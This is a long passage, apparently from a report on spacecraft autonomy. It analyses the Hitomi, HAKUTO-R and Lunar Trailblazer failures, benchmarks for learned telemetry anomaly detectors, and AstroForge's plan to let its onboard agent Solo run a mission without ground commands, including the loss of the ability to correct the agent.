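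Operators can also break the deadlock if the design allows it. In an engineering bulletin, NASA (2020) recommends that operators be able to override a filter's automatic rejection of measurements. It also recommends a way to reset the filter's calculated uncertainty without changing its current estimate, so that the filter is more likely to accept new readings.

### Six hours before the thrusters fired

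Hitomi had a Sun sensor that could have served as the third source, but the fault logic did not use it. The sensor measured accurately only within 20 degrees, while normal observations allowed the Sun to be up to 30 degrees off, and the project did not want to interrupt observations with needless switches to safe mode. The software instead calculated the Sun's direction from its estimate of the satellite's orientation. That estimate was wrong, so the check meant to catch a wrong orientation had the same error.

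The designers had considered two other safeguards: an alarm for when the software stopped using tracker readings, and a switch to safe mode when the Sun was more than 41 degrees off. They left both out and expected operators to watch a counter in the telemetry instead, but JAXA found that nobody had properly explained this task to the operators. If the solar panels had faced the Sun squarely at the start, the 41-degree check would have triggered after about 1 hour and 53 minutes, about four hours before the thrusters fired. JAXA's analysis indicates that a switch to safe mode because of the Sun's direction would have kept the wheels in control and reset the estimated bias, so the thrusters would have stayed off.

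Hitomi had three radio contacts during those hours, beginning at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52. In each, the telemetry showed a wrong orientation and unusual temperatures, and in the two in daylight it also showed reduced power. But since 17 March JAXA had used its overseas stations only to measure the satellite's distance, without monitoring the telemetry. Operators had also let the turn to the new target begin at the end of a contact, so nobody could watch it finish.

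Meanwhile the wheels were accumulating angular momentum. Electromagnets normally remove it by pushing against the Earth's magnetic field, but they could not do this properly because the spacecraft's orientation was wrong. At the last contact the wheels held 112 of a permitted 120 newton-metre-seconds. JAXA estimates that they passed the limit between 10:06 and 10:10. The software treated this as a problem with wheel control and switched to a safe mode that used the thrusters.

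That response was appropriate. The spacecraft switched to backup units and was then meant to find the Sun with its Sun sensor, turn its panels towards it and wait for commands. But its thruster settings had been wrong for 27 days.

The settings dated from the end of February, when Hitomi extended a long boom that carried some of its instruments. This changed how its mass was distributed, so the thrusters needed a new table of firing times. A support company prepared the table with two development tools that had no manual. The first tool produced some negative numbers that had to be entered into the second as positive ones, but the operator was doing this job for the first time and did not know to change them. Someone orally asked a colleague to run the simulator but did not explain that the new thruster settings needed checking, and nobody verified the result. JAXA did not make a final check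 either, and an operator sent the settings to the satellite on 28 February.

In a simplified example, JAXA shows how the wrong signs reversed the thrusters. To turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, the four thrusters should fire for 0, 100, 0 and 100 units of time. With the wrong signs, the table gives 0, −100, 0 and −100. To save fuel, the software subtracts the smallest value from all four, which leaves 100, 0, 100 and 0. That is the pattern for turning in the positive direction, so a command to slow the rotation would speed it up.

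JAXA calculates that the bases of the solar panels would fail at a rotation rate of about 150 degrees per second, and the boom at 90 to 125, depending on the axis. It estimates that the satellite broke up at about 10:37, half an hour after control switched to the thrusters.

| | Rotation | Thruster firing |
|---|---|---|
| What was true | The satellite was still, and the recovered star tracker was right | The satellite was turning slowly, and its thruster settings had wrong signs |
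| What the software calculated or assumed | The satellite was turning, and the tracker was wrong | Wheel control had failed, and the thrusters could take over |
| What it did | Set the satellite turning and ignored the tracker | Spun the satellite faster until it broke |
| Test that would have shown the flaw | A simulated loss of tracker lock just after a filter reset | A simulator run with the new settings before upload |
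| Could the ground have intervened? | Yes, from 05:49, if someone had monitored the telemetry | Yes, during the 27 days before the firing; probably not once it began |

JAXA reproduced both failures in simulations after the loss, so both tests were technically possible beforehand. The exact course of events is less certain because no telemetry survives from the minutes around 04:10 or from the thruster firing. JAXA inferred what happened in both periods from later readings and simulations.

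### HAKUTO-R and the floor of Atlas Crater

ispace, a company in Tokyo, tried to land HAKUTO-R Mission 1 on the Moon on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. The lander began its descent from about 100 km at 00:40 and was due to touch down an hour later. For most of that time, the altitude that the software calculated from the lander's motion agreed with the readings of its laser rangefinder, SpaceNews reports.

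The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas Crater. The ground dropped about 3 km, so the measured altitude rose sharply although the lander was still descending. ispace (2023) says that the gap between the measured and estimated altitudes was larger than the software allowed. The software treated the rangefinder as faulty and ignored it from then on. Ryo Ujiie, the company's chief technology officer, told reporters that ispace had deliberately chosen this rule to protect the lander from a failed sensor.

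The lander then slowed to less than 1 metre per second, upright, as planned. But when the software calculated an altitude of zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending at about 1 metre per second until it ran out of propellant, then fell and hit the ground at more than 100 metres per second. This is consistent with a free fall from 5 km in the Moon's gravity, which ends at about 127 metres per second.

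ispace had originally planned to land in Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. There, a sudden jump of 3 km probably would have meant a broken sensor, and the rule would have been sensible. The company moved the site into Atlas Crater after the critical design review of February 2021, to make the mission more valuable to itself and its customers. ispace had run numerous landing simulations, but acknowledges that they did not adequately represent the terrain along the new route. Draper, an American company, had developed the software. ispace nevertheless accepted the blame because it had set the requirements.

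| | HAKUTO-R Mission 1 |
|---|---|
| What was true | The lander was about 5 km above the surface, and the rangefinder was right |
| What the software calculated or assumed | The altitude was zero, and the rangefinder was faulty |
| What it did | Ignored the rangefinder and sank slowly until the propellant ran out |
| Test that would have shown the flaw | A simulated descent along the actual route, including the crater rim |
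| Could the ground have intervened? | Contact lasted until impact, but neither ispace nor SpaceNews reports a command that could have restored the rangefinder |

A radio signal takes only about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon, so distance would not have stopped operators from intervening. But they would have had to recognise the error during the descent and have a suitable command ready.

The software could also have checked for a contradiction in its own figures. The lander was still descending at 1 metre per second after its calculated altitude reached zero, so a minute later that altitude would have been 60 metres below the surface. A rule could have brought the rangefinder back into use at that point. This would have saved the lander only if it had enough propellant left to descend another 5 km and brake a second time. At 1 metre per second, that descent would take about 83 minutes. ispace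 also does not explain how a 3 km drop in the terrain led to an error of about 5 km.

The company's second lander, Resilience, shows why designers worry about faulty rangefinders. It crashed in June 2025 after its rangefinder supplied no altitude until the lander was less than half a mile from the ground, according to *Japan's ispace blames 'hard landing' on moon on Laser Range Finder* (Sookdeo, 2025). ispace found no fault in the software that time but was unsure why the rangefinder had failed. *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says* mentions the reflectivity of the surface and the angle of the laser as possible causes. Trusting the rangefinder would have prevented the first lander's error, but it would not have saved Resilience.

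### Lunar Trailblazer and the resets

Lunar Trailblazer was a $72 million orbiter meant to map water on the Moon. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech) led the project, JPL managed it, and Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft. It launched on 26 February 2025, and controllers lost contact with it the next day. NPR obtained the investigation's findings through a freedom of information request and published them in *NASA lost a lunar spacecraft one day after launch* (2026).

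NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) attributes the loss to solar panels pointing the wrong way, combined with "many erroneous on-board fault management actions". The board judged that the team could have recovered from any one of the anomalies, given enough time.

The pointing error was a wrong sign. A positive command turned each panel's motorised joint clockwise, but the flight software defined its axes the other way round and treated positive angles as counter-clockwise. If the Sun was at +90 degrees, for example, the panel would turn to −90 degrees and face directly away from it. NPR reports that the panels did point 180 degrees away from the Sun. The error was in a fixed value that safe mode used, so safe mode cut off power when it was meant to secure it.

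Lockheed Martin had tested the joints and confirmed that they turned clockwise, as the hardware documents specified. Engineers noted that the two panels turned in opposite directions, but closed the matter with the comment that the flight software allowed for this. They never checked which way the panels ended up facing when run by the final flight software. Such a test was on the list of tests that the project was not supposed to drop, but the project overlooked that Lockheed Martin's testing departed from flight conditions in this way.

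The team discovered the error in flight and turned the panels towards the Sun. But it did not change the setting in permanent memory, so the panels went back to the wrong position each time the system reset.

Other faults kept causing resets. A protection rule against excessive voltage had too low a threshold and raised four false alarms. The response to the alarm was supposed to stop the safe-mode sequence, but it used a command that did not work with this flight software. The alarm response and the safe-mode sequence then both tried to control the solar panels, and the computer rebooted. The link between the computer and the power system was also unreliable, and the fault logic's response to errors on it led to further resets. Eventually the fault logic reached its built-in limit on reboots.

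Resetting the power unit also switched off the radio, which left the radio and its software in different states. For about four hours the operators could detect the spacecraft's signal but could not send commands or receive telemetry. They had already prepared commands to turn the panels and correct the safe-mode settings and voltage threshold. After a third restart the radio started properly, but the battery ran out within five minutes.

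| | Solar panels | Voltage protection | Radio |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was true | They faced away from the Sun | The voltage was safe | A power reset had changed its state |
| What the software calculated or assumed | They faced the Sun | The voltage was too high | The radio was in its earlier state |
| What it did | Restored the wrong position after each reset | Started responses that collided and led to resets | Left the radio unable to receive commands or send telemetry |
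| Test that would have shown the flaw | Running the final flight software and checking where the panels pointed | Comparing the loaded threshold with the approved value, and running both sequences together | Cutting power to the radio and then trying to send it a command |
| Could the ground have intervened? | Yes, and it did, but only until the next reset | Yes, but the team did not change the threshold in time | Not during the four hours without commands |

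NASA names the panel test as one that should have caught the error. The tests for the voltage protection and the radio are inferred from the faults NASA describes.

Staffing and telemetry choices also made the recovery harder. The mission had no formal anomaly team, and nobody was clearly in charge when an anomaly began. Specialists were not present when the signal disappeared at about 4:30 a.m. Pacific time, and joined remotely between about 6 and 8 a.m. The operators from Caltech and JPL did not know the flight software well enough to handle the faults. To save effort, designers had left out some of the telemetry that Lockheed Martin's missions usually sent, such as a counter of received commands, so the team could not be sure which commands had arrived. According to NASA, a power specialist checking the battery's charge before the signal disappeared would have seen a serious problem.

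Controllers kept listening for Lunar Trailblazer until July. NASA JPL's *NASA's Lunar Trailblazer Moon Mission Ends* reports that the spacecraft was spinning slowly as it drifted away, and that the team hoped its panels might catch enough sunlight to restart the radio.

### Late changes and earlier tests

On all three missions, engineers changed something after the tests or reviews that should have covered it. ispace changed the terrain its lander would cross but kept the old altimeter limit. JAXA changed Hitomi's thruster settings in orbit, outside its prelaunch plan. The Remote Agent project had refused to upload a patch because the team had not tested it enough. Nobody stopped the upload of Hitomi's new settings on those grounds, partly because JAXA and its contractor had not agreed on a step at which someone had to confirm the test results.

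Lunar Trailblazer had several late changes. Its final launch trajectory arrived shortly before the spacecraft left for the launch site. On that trajectory the star tracker would not have been able to find its stars, so Lockheed Martin loaded a new safe-mode configuration and ran a shortened test. Engineers could no longer move the panels by then, so the test could not reveal the sign error. The voltage threshold was also wrong. A power specialist found problems in the power system during testing, designed an additional circuit card and documented a corrected threshold, but nobody copied it into the fault protection documents or the software.

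Lockheed Martin had also counted on Janus, an earlier NASA mission with a similar design, to expose problems first. After NASA cancelled Janus, the Lunar Trailblazer project did not reassess its risks. The Janus design has the same wrong definition of the panel axes, and NASA recommends correcting it and fully testing the panels if anyone takes that spacecraft out of storage.

A short test can be enough after a small change, but someone has to work out which earlier results depended on what changed. For HAKUTO-R, the change of landing site affected whether the altimeter's rejection limit was still suitable, which is easy to overlook because the limit itself stayed the same. The lander would have passed the old simulations again because they contained the wrong terrain.

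### Several hypotheses or simpler logic

One response to these losses is to build software that considers several explanations for a fault at once, as Livingstone 2 did. Hitomi is the best argument for this. When the tracker and the estimate disagreed, either could have been wrong. If the tracker was wrong, the panels still faced the Sun and power should have stayed normal. By 05:49 the telemetry showed lower power and unexpected temperatures, which fit a wrong estimate instead. A diagnosis program with a model of the panels and the Sun could have ruled out a faulty tracker four hours before the thrusters fired.

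The argument is weaker for the other two spacecraft, because the program can only find an explanation that its model includes. On HAKUTO-R, the model would have needed a map of the crater, or at least to allow for the ground dropping by 3 km. Engineers who had left the rim out of their simulations might have left it out of the model too. On Lunar Trailblazer, a model with the same wrong axis definition would have predicted that the panels faced the Sun. The program would have detected the missing power but might have attributed it to a faulty panel, switch or sensor. It could have found the error by turning the panels and measuring whether the power increased, but a simple search routine could do that without diagnosis. JAXA mentions that engineers were developing a way for a later satellite, SLATS, to find the Sun from the power its panels generate.

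The opposite response is to simplify the logic and test it more fully. Of the three losses, Lunar Trailblazer is the strongest evidence for this approach. NASA criticises the design for letting two parallel authorities put the spacecraft into safe mode, and says that Lockheed Martin had not examined what would happen when its sequences ran at the same time. Adding a diagnosis program would have created more interactions to test, and the program would have had to keep working through repeated reboots.

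But Hitomi's one-degree rule and HAKUTO-R's altitude filter also failed, and they were about as simple as such checks can be. More testing of the same kind would not necessarily have helped. JAXA reports that a comprehensive test of Hitomi's attitude control a year before launch found no problems. The missions lacked tests of specific situations, such as Hitomi's star tracker losing lock after a reset, HAKUTO-R's lander passing over a crater rim, or Lunar Trailblazer's final software moving its actual solar panels.

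For these three losses, the evidence that better tests would have helped is stronger than the evidence that more advanced reasoning would have. JAXA reproduced Hitomi's failures in simulation, NASA identified a test that should have caught the panel error, and ispace blamed inadequate simulations of the terrain. No investigators report running a diagnosis program on the recorded data to see whether it would have found the right cause. Someone could do that for Hitomi, at least, with the telemetry from the three contacts.

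JAXA's recommendations combine both approaches on a small scale. JAXA recommended that software not keep rejecting a star tracker for long while relying only on its own estimate. When tracker data are unavailable, the software should use actual measurements, such as Sun sensor readings or the power from the panels, to decide whether the orientation is wrong. Comparing two explanations with independent evidence in this way takes a few rules and no general search program.

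Neither approach removes the need to test the recovery itself. If an agent had correctly diagnosed Hitomi's problem and then requested the thruster-based safe mode, the wrong settings would still have spun the satellite. The same risk applies to any agent that hands a difficult fault to conventional fault protection.

Because the three investigations examined only spacecraft that failed, their reports cannot show whether rules that reject implausible sensor readings save more spacecraft than they endanger. Such rules may have protected many other spacecraft from noise and broken instruments without anyone writing an investigation report.

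## Learned fault monitors: telemetry benchmarks and AstroForge's Solo

Fixed rules, Livingstone's models and a rational agent's plans all depend on people anticipating a fault, or at least the parts and conditions involved. A learned fault monitor instead derives its model of normal behaviour from recorded telemetry. Engineers give a program months or years of measurements, and it adjusts its parameters until it can reproduce the usual patterns. In operation, it raises an alarm when new readings don't fit those patterns.

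Such a monitor can react to faults that nobody has described in advance. But it also reacts to other unfamiliar events, many of which are harmless.

### From telemetry to an alarm

Most learned monitors follow the same steps:

1. Predict the next reading from earlier ones, or compress a stretch of telemetry into a few numbers and reconstruct it from them.
2. Subtract the prediction or reconstruction from the actual readings to get the error.
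3. Smooth the errors, so that a single odd reading counts for less, and compare them with a threshold.
4. Group neighbouring errors above the threshold into one alarm.

Suppose that a battery's temperature rises and falls between 10 and 20 °C once per orbit, and that a conventional monitor raises an alarm below 5 or above 25. The heater control jams and the temperature stays at 15. The conventional monitor raises no alarm because 15 is within its limits. A learned monitor predicts 20 at the warmest point of the orbit, so its error there is 5. If its errors normally average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold five standard deviations above the average is 0.7. The error exceeds this threshold, and the learned monitor raises an alarm. Engineers call such a reading a contextual anomaly because it is abnormal only for the time at which it occurs.

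But in the same example, a program that relies mostly on the last few readings will soon predict 15 too, and the error will disappear while the heater is still jammed. A slow drift may never produce a large error. With reconstruction, a program that is too flexible can reproduce faulty readings as well as healthy ones. And if the training data contain an unnoticed fault, the program learns to treat it as normal.

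A large error also shows which channel is unusual but not why. Unlike Livingstone, a monitor trained only on healthy telemetry has no description of possible faults, so a person or another system has to diagnose the problem before it can be repaired.

### JPL's detector and its false alarms

In the best-known early trial, Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues at JPL trained a separate neural network for each telemetry channel (*Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*, 2018). Each was an LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which uses information retained from earlier readings to predict the next ones. The test data came from the Earth satellite SMAP and the Mars rover Curiosity, and included 105 anomalies in 82 channels.

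Their threshold has the form

ε = μ + zσ

where μ is the average of the recent smoothed errors, σ is their standard deviation, and z is a multiplier. The program tries several values of z. It prefers one that, once the errors above the threshold are gone, leaves a much lower average and spread, but it penalises a value that flags many readings. Each channel thus gets a threshold that changes with its recent behaviour. A further step discards error peaks that barely stand out from the ordinary ones.

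The detector found 84 of the 105 anomalies (80%) and raised 12 false alarms, so 87.5% of its alarms were correct. But the tests covered only about five days around each known anomaly. Twelve false alarms in 82 channels over five days is roughly one per channel every 34 days. At that rate, a spacecraft with 700 monitored channels would have about 20 false alarms a day.

This rough estimate fits what happened in practice. JPL tried the detector on more than 700 SMAP channels as the data arrived on Earth, and from October 2017 it found several anomalies that engineers confirmed. But Hundman and colleagues still called the false alarm rate a major obstacle to wider use by the operations team.

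Researchers then used the same data to compare hundreds of newer detectors, often with flattering results. Wu and Keogh (2021), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed and are Creating the Illusion of Progress*, argued that many anomalies in such collections, including NASA's, were trivial to find and that some labels were wrong. Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, criticised point adjustment, a scoring method that counts every reading in an anomaly as found if the detector flags even one of them.

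A detector that flags 1% of readings at random shows the effect. In 10,000 readings that contain one anomaly of 300 readings, it has a 95% chance of hitting the anomaly at least once. If it does, it gets credit for all 300. It also raises about 97 false flags elsewhere. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) would then be 300 out of 397, or 76%, and its recall (the share of anomalous readings found) would be 100%. The usual combined score, F1, would be 0.86 out of 1.

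### The European benchmarks

Kotowski, Haskamp and colleagues (2024) built a larger test with spacecraft operators, the *European Space Agency Benchmark for Anomaly Detection in Satellite Telemetry*. It uses real telemetry from two unnamed missions:

| | Mission 1 | Mission 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the record | 14 years | 3.5 years |
| Telemetry channels | 76 | 100 |
| Labelled anomalies | 118 | 31 |
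| Rare but normal events | 78 | 613 |

The last row matters most for a fault monitor. A rare but normal event might be an unusual manoeuvre that operators ordered. If a detector on Mission 2 flagged every labelled event and nothing else, only 31 of its 644 alarms, or about one in 21, would be for anomalies. The dataset includes commands because they can help a detector distinguish anomalies from normal events. For example, a sudden change in current may be normal after an order to switch on a heater.

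The scoring counts whole events instead of single readings, which removes the reward for long anomalies. It also gives precision more weight than recall, through the formula

F₀.₅ = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5 scores 0.78 on the benchmark. If the two figures are swapped, it scores only 0.55, although F1 would be the same in both cases. The benchmark weights precision more heavily because operators have found that people stop reading alarms that are usually false. A detector that left its alarm on for 14 years would catch every event without raising a separate false alarm, so the benchmark also lowers the score according to how much normal time a detector flags.

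Kotowski and colleagues scored typical algorithms this way and concluded that operators would need new approaches. Their result is less encouraging than the 2018 figures, and their test was closer to real operations.

A smaller dataset came from OPS-SAT, a small satellite that the European Space Agency used to test software in orbit until it re-entered the atmosphere in May 2024. In *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry*, Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues (2025) cut recordings from nine channels into 2,123 short segments, labelled each one as normal or anomalous, and compared 30 methods. The labels let a program learn from examples of anomalies as well as from normal data. Monitoring a live stream is harder than sorting prepared segments, because the program also has to work out when an anomaly begins, and anomalies are far less common. A good score on OPS-SAT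 therefore doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise in a year.

### One real alarm in 527

When faults are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. A monitor that checks once a minute and wrongly reports a fault in 0.1% of checks would raise about 526 false alarms over a year's 525,600 checks. If the spacecraft has one real fault that year and the monitor detects it, only one alarm in 527 is real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.0002% per check, some 500 times lower.

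False alarms increase with the number of channels. Solo, which the asteroid-mining company AstroForge is developing, is meant to monitor nearly 2,500 sensors, according to Clubic's *Un vaisseau spatial piloté par une IA*. With a separate detector of this quality on each sensor, a spacecraft would have about 1.3 million false alarms a year. A system that judges all its sensors together would not necessarily have as many, but it would still need to reduce the overall rate.

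Persistence counts and grouping help, by an amount that depends on why the false alarms occur. If every false alarm is independent of the others, requiring three in a row reduces 526 a year to one in about 1,900 years. But many false alarms have a cause that lasts, such as an unusual orientation that warms one side of the spacecraft. Assume that half of the 526 are isolated and the other half come in episodes of ten minutes:

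| Treatment | False alarms per year | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 526 | 1 in 527 |
| Grouping each episode into one alarm | 289 | 1 in 290 |
| Grouping, and requiring three bad checks in a row | 26 | 1 in 27 |

The remaining 26 come from real but harmless changes in the telemetry. A longer persistence count would remove them only if it exceeded ten minutes, and the monitor would then respond too late to a fault that becomes critical in five. Distinguishing these changes from faults requires information about their cause, such as a record of commands or a model of how sunlight heats the spacecraft.

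The harm a false alarm does depends on what follows it. If an engineer on the ground needs 20 minutes to dismiss each one, 526 false alarms a year take up about 175 hours. Aboard a spacecraft where the monitor can order repairs, the same alarms would cause more than one needless repair a day. Engineers can therefore use a detector to direct people's attention long before it is good enough to act alone.

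### Learned software that has flown

The detectors in the NASA and European tests worked on recorded telemetry or on data that had reached the ground. A few spacecraft have run learned software on board, mostly for jobs other than fault detection. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Φ-Sat-1, a European satellite, used a small neural network to recognise cloudy images before sending them down. AFRL, the research laboratory of the US Air Force, sent a neural network to a small satellite, where it controlled the satellite's orientation within a single orbit, without human intervention. That network had authority over the hardware but did not look for faults.

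The closest flight precedent for a learned fault monitor is CAPSTONE, a small satellite in orbit around the Moon. Advanced Space (2024), the company that operates it, reports uploading a machine-learning model called SigmaZero to classify anomalies in the spacecraft's navigation. The US intelligence research agency IARPA, which funded the work, called the results a significant milestone in a statement that Advanced Space published. Both organisations had an interest in the outcome. Classifying navigation anomalies is also only part of fault handling, which requires choosing a response and checking that it worked.

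A model that is accurate at launch may become less accurate as batteries lose capacity and solar panels degrade, because normal readings gradually move away from the training data. Geng and colleagues, who studied software that selects images for transmission, distinguish between a change in the data, a reason to doubt the model, and proof that the model has got worse. Their system keeps a sample of the images the model did not select, because a failing model could otherwise discard the evidence of its failure. In a simulated disaster survey where only 10% of the data could be sent, the system delivered 14.3% more of the critical images than a simpler rule-based one.

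The same danger exists for faults if a learned monitor decides which telemetry to send, because engineers on Earth then see mainly the readings it selected. A fixed sample of readings, chosen without the monitor, would let them discover what it had missed.

### What the loss of Odin showed

AstroForge's interest in autonomy follows the loss of Odin, its first deep-space craft, which it had hoped would show whether a particular asteroid was metallic. Odin launched on 26 February 2025 on the same rocket as Lunar Trailblazer, and AstroForge also lost contact with it about a day later.

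In *Odin't*, the company's own account, Snowden describes how help from the ground failed first. The main ground station, in Australia, had technical trouble while Odin was closest to Earth. About seven hours after launch, an amateur radio operator in Germany picked up a signal with a 22-metre dish. A day into the mission, the team discovered that one station was transmitting with the wrong polarisation and another had the wrong pointing coordinates. Missions were also competing for time on the large antennas. The team kept sending commands for more than 18 hours a day but saw no further sign that Odin had received any.

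The spacecraft had weaknesses of its own, and AstroForge knew about several before launch. The radio's power amplifier did not switch on by default. The battery would last only about 2.5 hours if the solar panels did not open, and a test had revealed a possible problem with opening them. The company put Odin's chance of success at 30%. Its leading theory is that the panels never fully extended and locked, and another possibility is that the spacecraft was tumbling.

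These events support some autonomy, because a spacecraft that needs a command before it can transmit a strong signal depends on a ground network that may fail when the command is needed. But an amplifier that is on by default, or a stored command with a timer, would solve that problem without software that learns. An agent aboard could not have corrected the pointing of a ground antenna. If a panel had jammed, an agent could have tried again to open it, but Snowden says Odin's safe mode would already have done this periodically.

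An agent might have rationed the remaining power better, for example by transmitting less often but at predictable times. Nobody can check this, because AstroForge received too little telemetry to establish what went wrong.

The company's changes to its next spacecraft, DeepSpace-2, are mostly conventional. Gialich (2025), in *Spacecraft Test and Integration*, writes that the radio can now send at 100 bits per second, slower than Odin's minimum of 1,600. With the same transmitter power, each bit carries 16 times as much energy and is easier to pick out from the noise. One short message contains the spacecraft's entire state of health. To test Odin's solar panels, engineers carried the spacecraft outside around noon for more than two weeks and got at most five minutes of continuous power. They now have lamps that match the Sun's strength.

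Gialich, AstroForge's chief executive, told Aerospace America (2026) that the company had built Odin in eight and a half months after rejecting a spacecraft it had ordered from a supplier. Haste and incomplete testing seem to have contributed more to the loss than the lack of an agent, though the exact cause is unknown.

### Solo and its two missions

AstroForge announced its plan for Solo on 22 September 2026. Solo is based on a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, which weighs how each item in a sequence relates to the others. *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027* (Wall, 2026) quotes the company's description of Solo as working "on top of" its existing flight software, which is deterministic and based on physics. This division of labour resembles ASE's on EO-1. Because nobody on Earth commands the spacecraft,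 it will matter a great deal how far the older software can block Solo's decisions.

The company wants to proceed in two steps:

| | DeepSpace-2 | Autonomy-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | A near-Earth asteroid | Earth orbit |
| Solo's authority | None: it makes decisions in shadow mode, and the spacecraft does not carry them out | Control of the mission after separation from the rocket |
| Role of the ground | Engineers control the spacecraft | Receives telemetry and science data, and sends no commands |
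| Planned launch | With the Moon lander IM-3 | On the first flight of Stoke Space's Nova rocket |

On Autonomy-1, Solo would also run COMPASS, a NASA instrument for studying the Sun. None of this has happened yet, and the schedule has already slipped. AstroForge expected DeepSpace-2 to leave in 2026, and one of its product pages gives late 2026. But Jspace News' *Intuitive Machines revenue rises to $269 million in Q3* (2026) reports that NASA lists IM-3 for early 2027. Zacks Equity Research's *LUNR Q3 Earnings Call Highlights Growth and 2027 Outlook* (2026) reports that the lander's builder is aiming for March or April. Dinner's *Stoke Space raises $1 billion for fully reusable rockets* (2026) reports that Stoke Space also wants to launch its first rocket in early 2027.

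The two steps could therefore happen in the wrong order. If Nova flew in February and IM-3 in April, Solo would take control of a spacecraft before it had run in shadow mode at all. First flights of new rockets are often late, so a delay to Nova may restore the planned order. Even so, DeepSpace-2 needs three to nine months to reach its asteroid, and Autonomy-1 may launch before much of that time has passed. AstroForge would then have to either delay Autonomy-1 to gather more shadow-mode results or launch it with little evidence from them.

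Gialich says Autonomy-1 will be the first space mission to complete its work after separation "without a single command from the ground". Taken literally, this is wrong, because Sputnik 1 had no command receiver and transmitted for three weeks in 1957. The claim is more interesting if it covers only spacecraft that control their orientation, operate an instrument and handle their own faults.

AstroForge's stronger argument for the plan is cost, not signal delay. Clubic describes about a hundred operators who worked in eight-hour shifts for NASA's asteroid mission OSIRIS-REx, and a company with a fleet of small spacecraft could not afford that for each one. AstroForge gives the radio range of its deep-space craft as up to 20 million km, at which a signal takes 67 seconds each way. That delay rules out help from the ground with a fault that becomes critical within a minute, but not with most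 others. In Earth orbit, the delay hardly matters.

### What shadow mode can prove

In shadow mode, engineers can compare Solo's decisions with what they themselves would have done, at almost no risk to the spacecraft. How much this proves depends on the number of faults. If Solo has a probability p of deciding wrongly in a fault, the chance that it makes no mistake in n independent faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that a perfect record leaves plausible:

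p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Independent faults, all decided correctly | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

After 30 faults without a mistake, Solo's true error rate could still be almost 10%. With one mistake in 30, it could be as high as about 15%. These estimates assume that the faults are independent. If a loose connector causes 20 similar faults, 20 correct decisions are little better evidence than one.

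Thirty faults are a lot for one flight. ASE had about 25 anomalies in 22 months, many caused by errors in its own models. At that rate, DeepSpace-2 would have about ten in a nine-month journey, or three or four in a three-month one, and some would be trivial. In 143 days, Livingstone 2 encountered no real fault in the parts it monitored.

The same flight would provide much better evidence about false alarms, because one could occur at any moment when nothing was wrong. If Solo went nine months without a false alarm, AstroForge could be 95% confident that the long-run rate was below about four a year. Engineers would need to consider this figure separately from the one for fault decisions, because a system that never responded to anything would also have no false alarms.

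AstroForge could test many more decisions by feeding Solo false readings, as the Remote Agent team did, while the real flight software continued to receive the true ones. It could do the same with ground hardware. But these tests would cover only faults that engineers had thought of, and Solo's main advantage is supposed to be in handling faults they hadn't.

However many events engineers record in shadow mode, they can't see the consequences of a decision that the spacecraft doesn't carry out. Suppose Solo would restart a radio that has stopped responding, but the engineers switch to the backup and regain contact. They still don't know whether the restart would have worked too, or would have left the radio unable to receive, as a power reset did on Lunar Trailblazer.

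The problem grows with each step of a repair. After the engineers switch to the backup, Solo's next decision concerns a spacecraft in a state they chose. Solo never has to deal with the results of its own first step, though it would have to on Autonomy-1. If it tends to turn a small problem into a larger one through a series of plausible actions, shadow mode will show only the first action each time.

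People could check ASE's choices of cloudy images to delete by looking at the images. Repairs are harder to judge, because AstroForge would need a simulator to estimate what Solo's choice would have done, and the estimate's accuracy would depend on the simulator's. Agreement with the engineers is also an incomplete test, since they can be wrong and Solo may have found a better response.

The safest way to learn the consequences of an agent's decisions is to let it carry out a few reversible actions while people can still intervene. JPL handed over authority to ASE this way. Geng and colleagues propose a similar sequence for a retrained model, which would first run in shadow or restricted operation and then take over in stages, while the satellite keeps the last verified version as a fallback. AstroForge's announced plan, by contrast, goes from giving its agent no authority on DeepSpace-2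 to giving it nearly full authority on Autonomy-1.

### Flying without a command receiver

AstroForge has said that it does not intend to send Autonomy-1 any commands, though the spacecraft may still have a receiver. Leaving the receiver out would protect a spacecraft from mistakes made on the ground, such as the commands that overloaded New Horizons' computer and the thruster settings that destroyed Hitomi. It would also protect the spacecraft from false commands sent by an intruder. And engineers who knew they could not help after launch would have a strong motive to test the complete spacecraft beforehand.

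A spacecraft without a receiver is also a clearer demonstration, because nobody could secretly rescue it. But AstroForge could achieve nearly the same by publishing a log of all transmissions from its ground stations and letting others listen for them.

The main objection to flying without a receiver is that people would be unable to correct the agent. Ground teams ended the deadlock on Deep Space 1 by stopping Remote Agent, and removed two harmful rules from ASE after it had missed or delayed contacts. Without a receiver, such a flaw would remain until the end of the mission. Geng and colleagues also rely on people on the ground to label data, retrain a drifting model and send up a signed replacement. Engineers might learn from Autonomy-1's telemetry exactly what Solo was doing wrong but have no way to change it.

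Existing standards support this. ECSS requires two-way contact in safe mode and calls for controllers to be able to switch off each autonomous function. The international Radio Regulations require spacecraft to carry devices that stop their transmissions on command, so that a stuck transmitter can't interfere with other signals indefinitely. American rules accept a timer or a limited battery life for this purpose. Spacecraft in Earth orbit also risk collision. Warnings usually come from radars and telescopes on the ground, and a spacecraft that can't receive them can't avoid debris it doesn't detect itself.

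Conventional software would need changes too. Many spacecraft have a command-loss timer, which switches to backup units if no command arrives for several days, on the assumption that the radio has failed. On a mission designed to run without commands, the timer would trigger this switch even when nothing was wrong.

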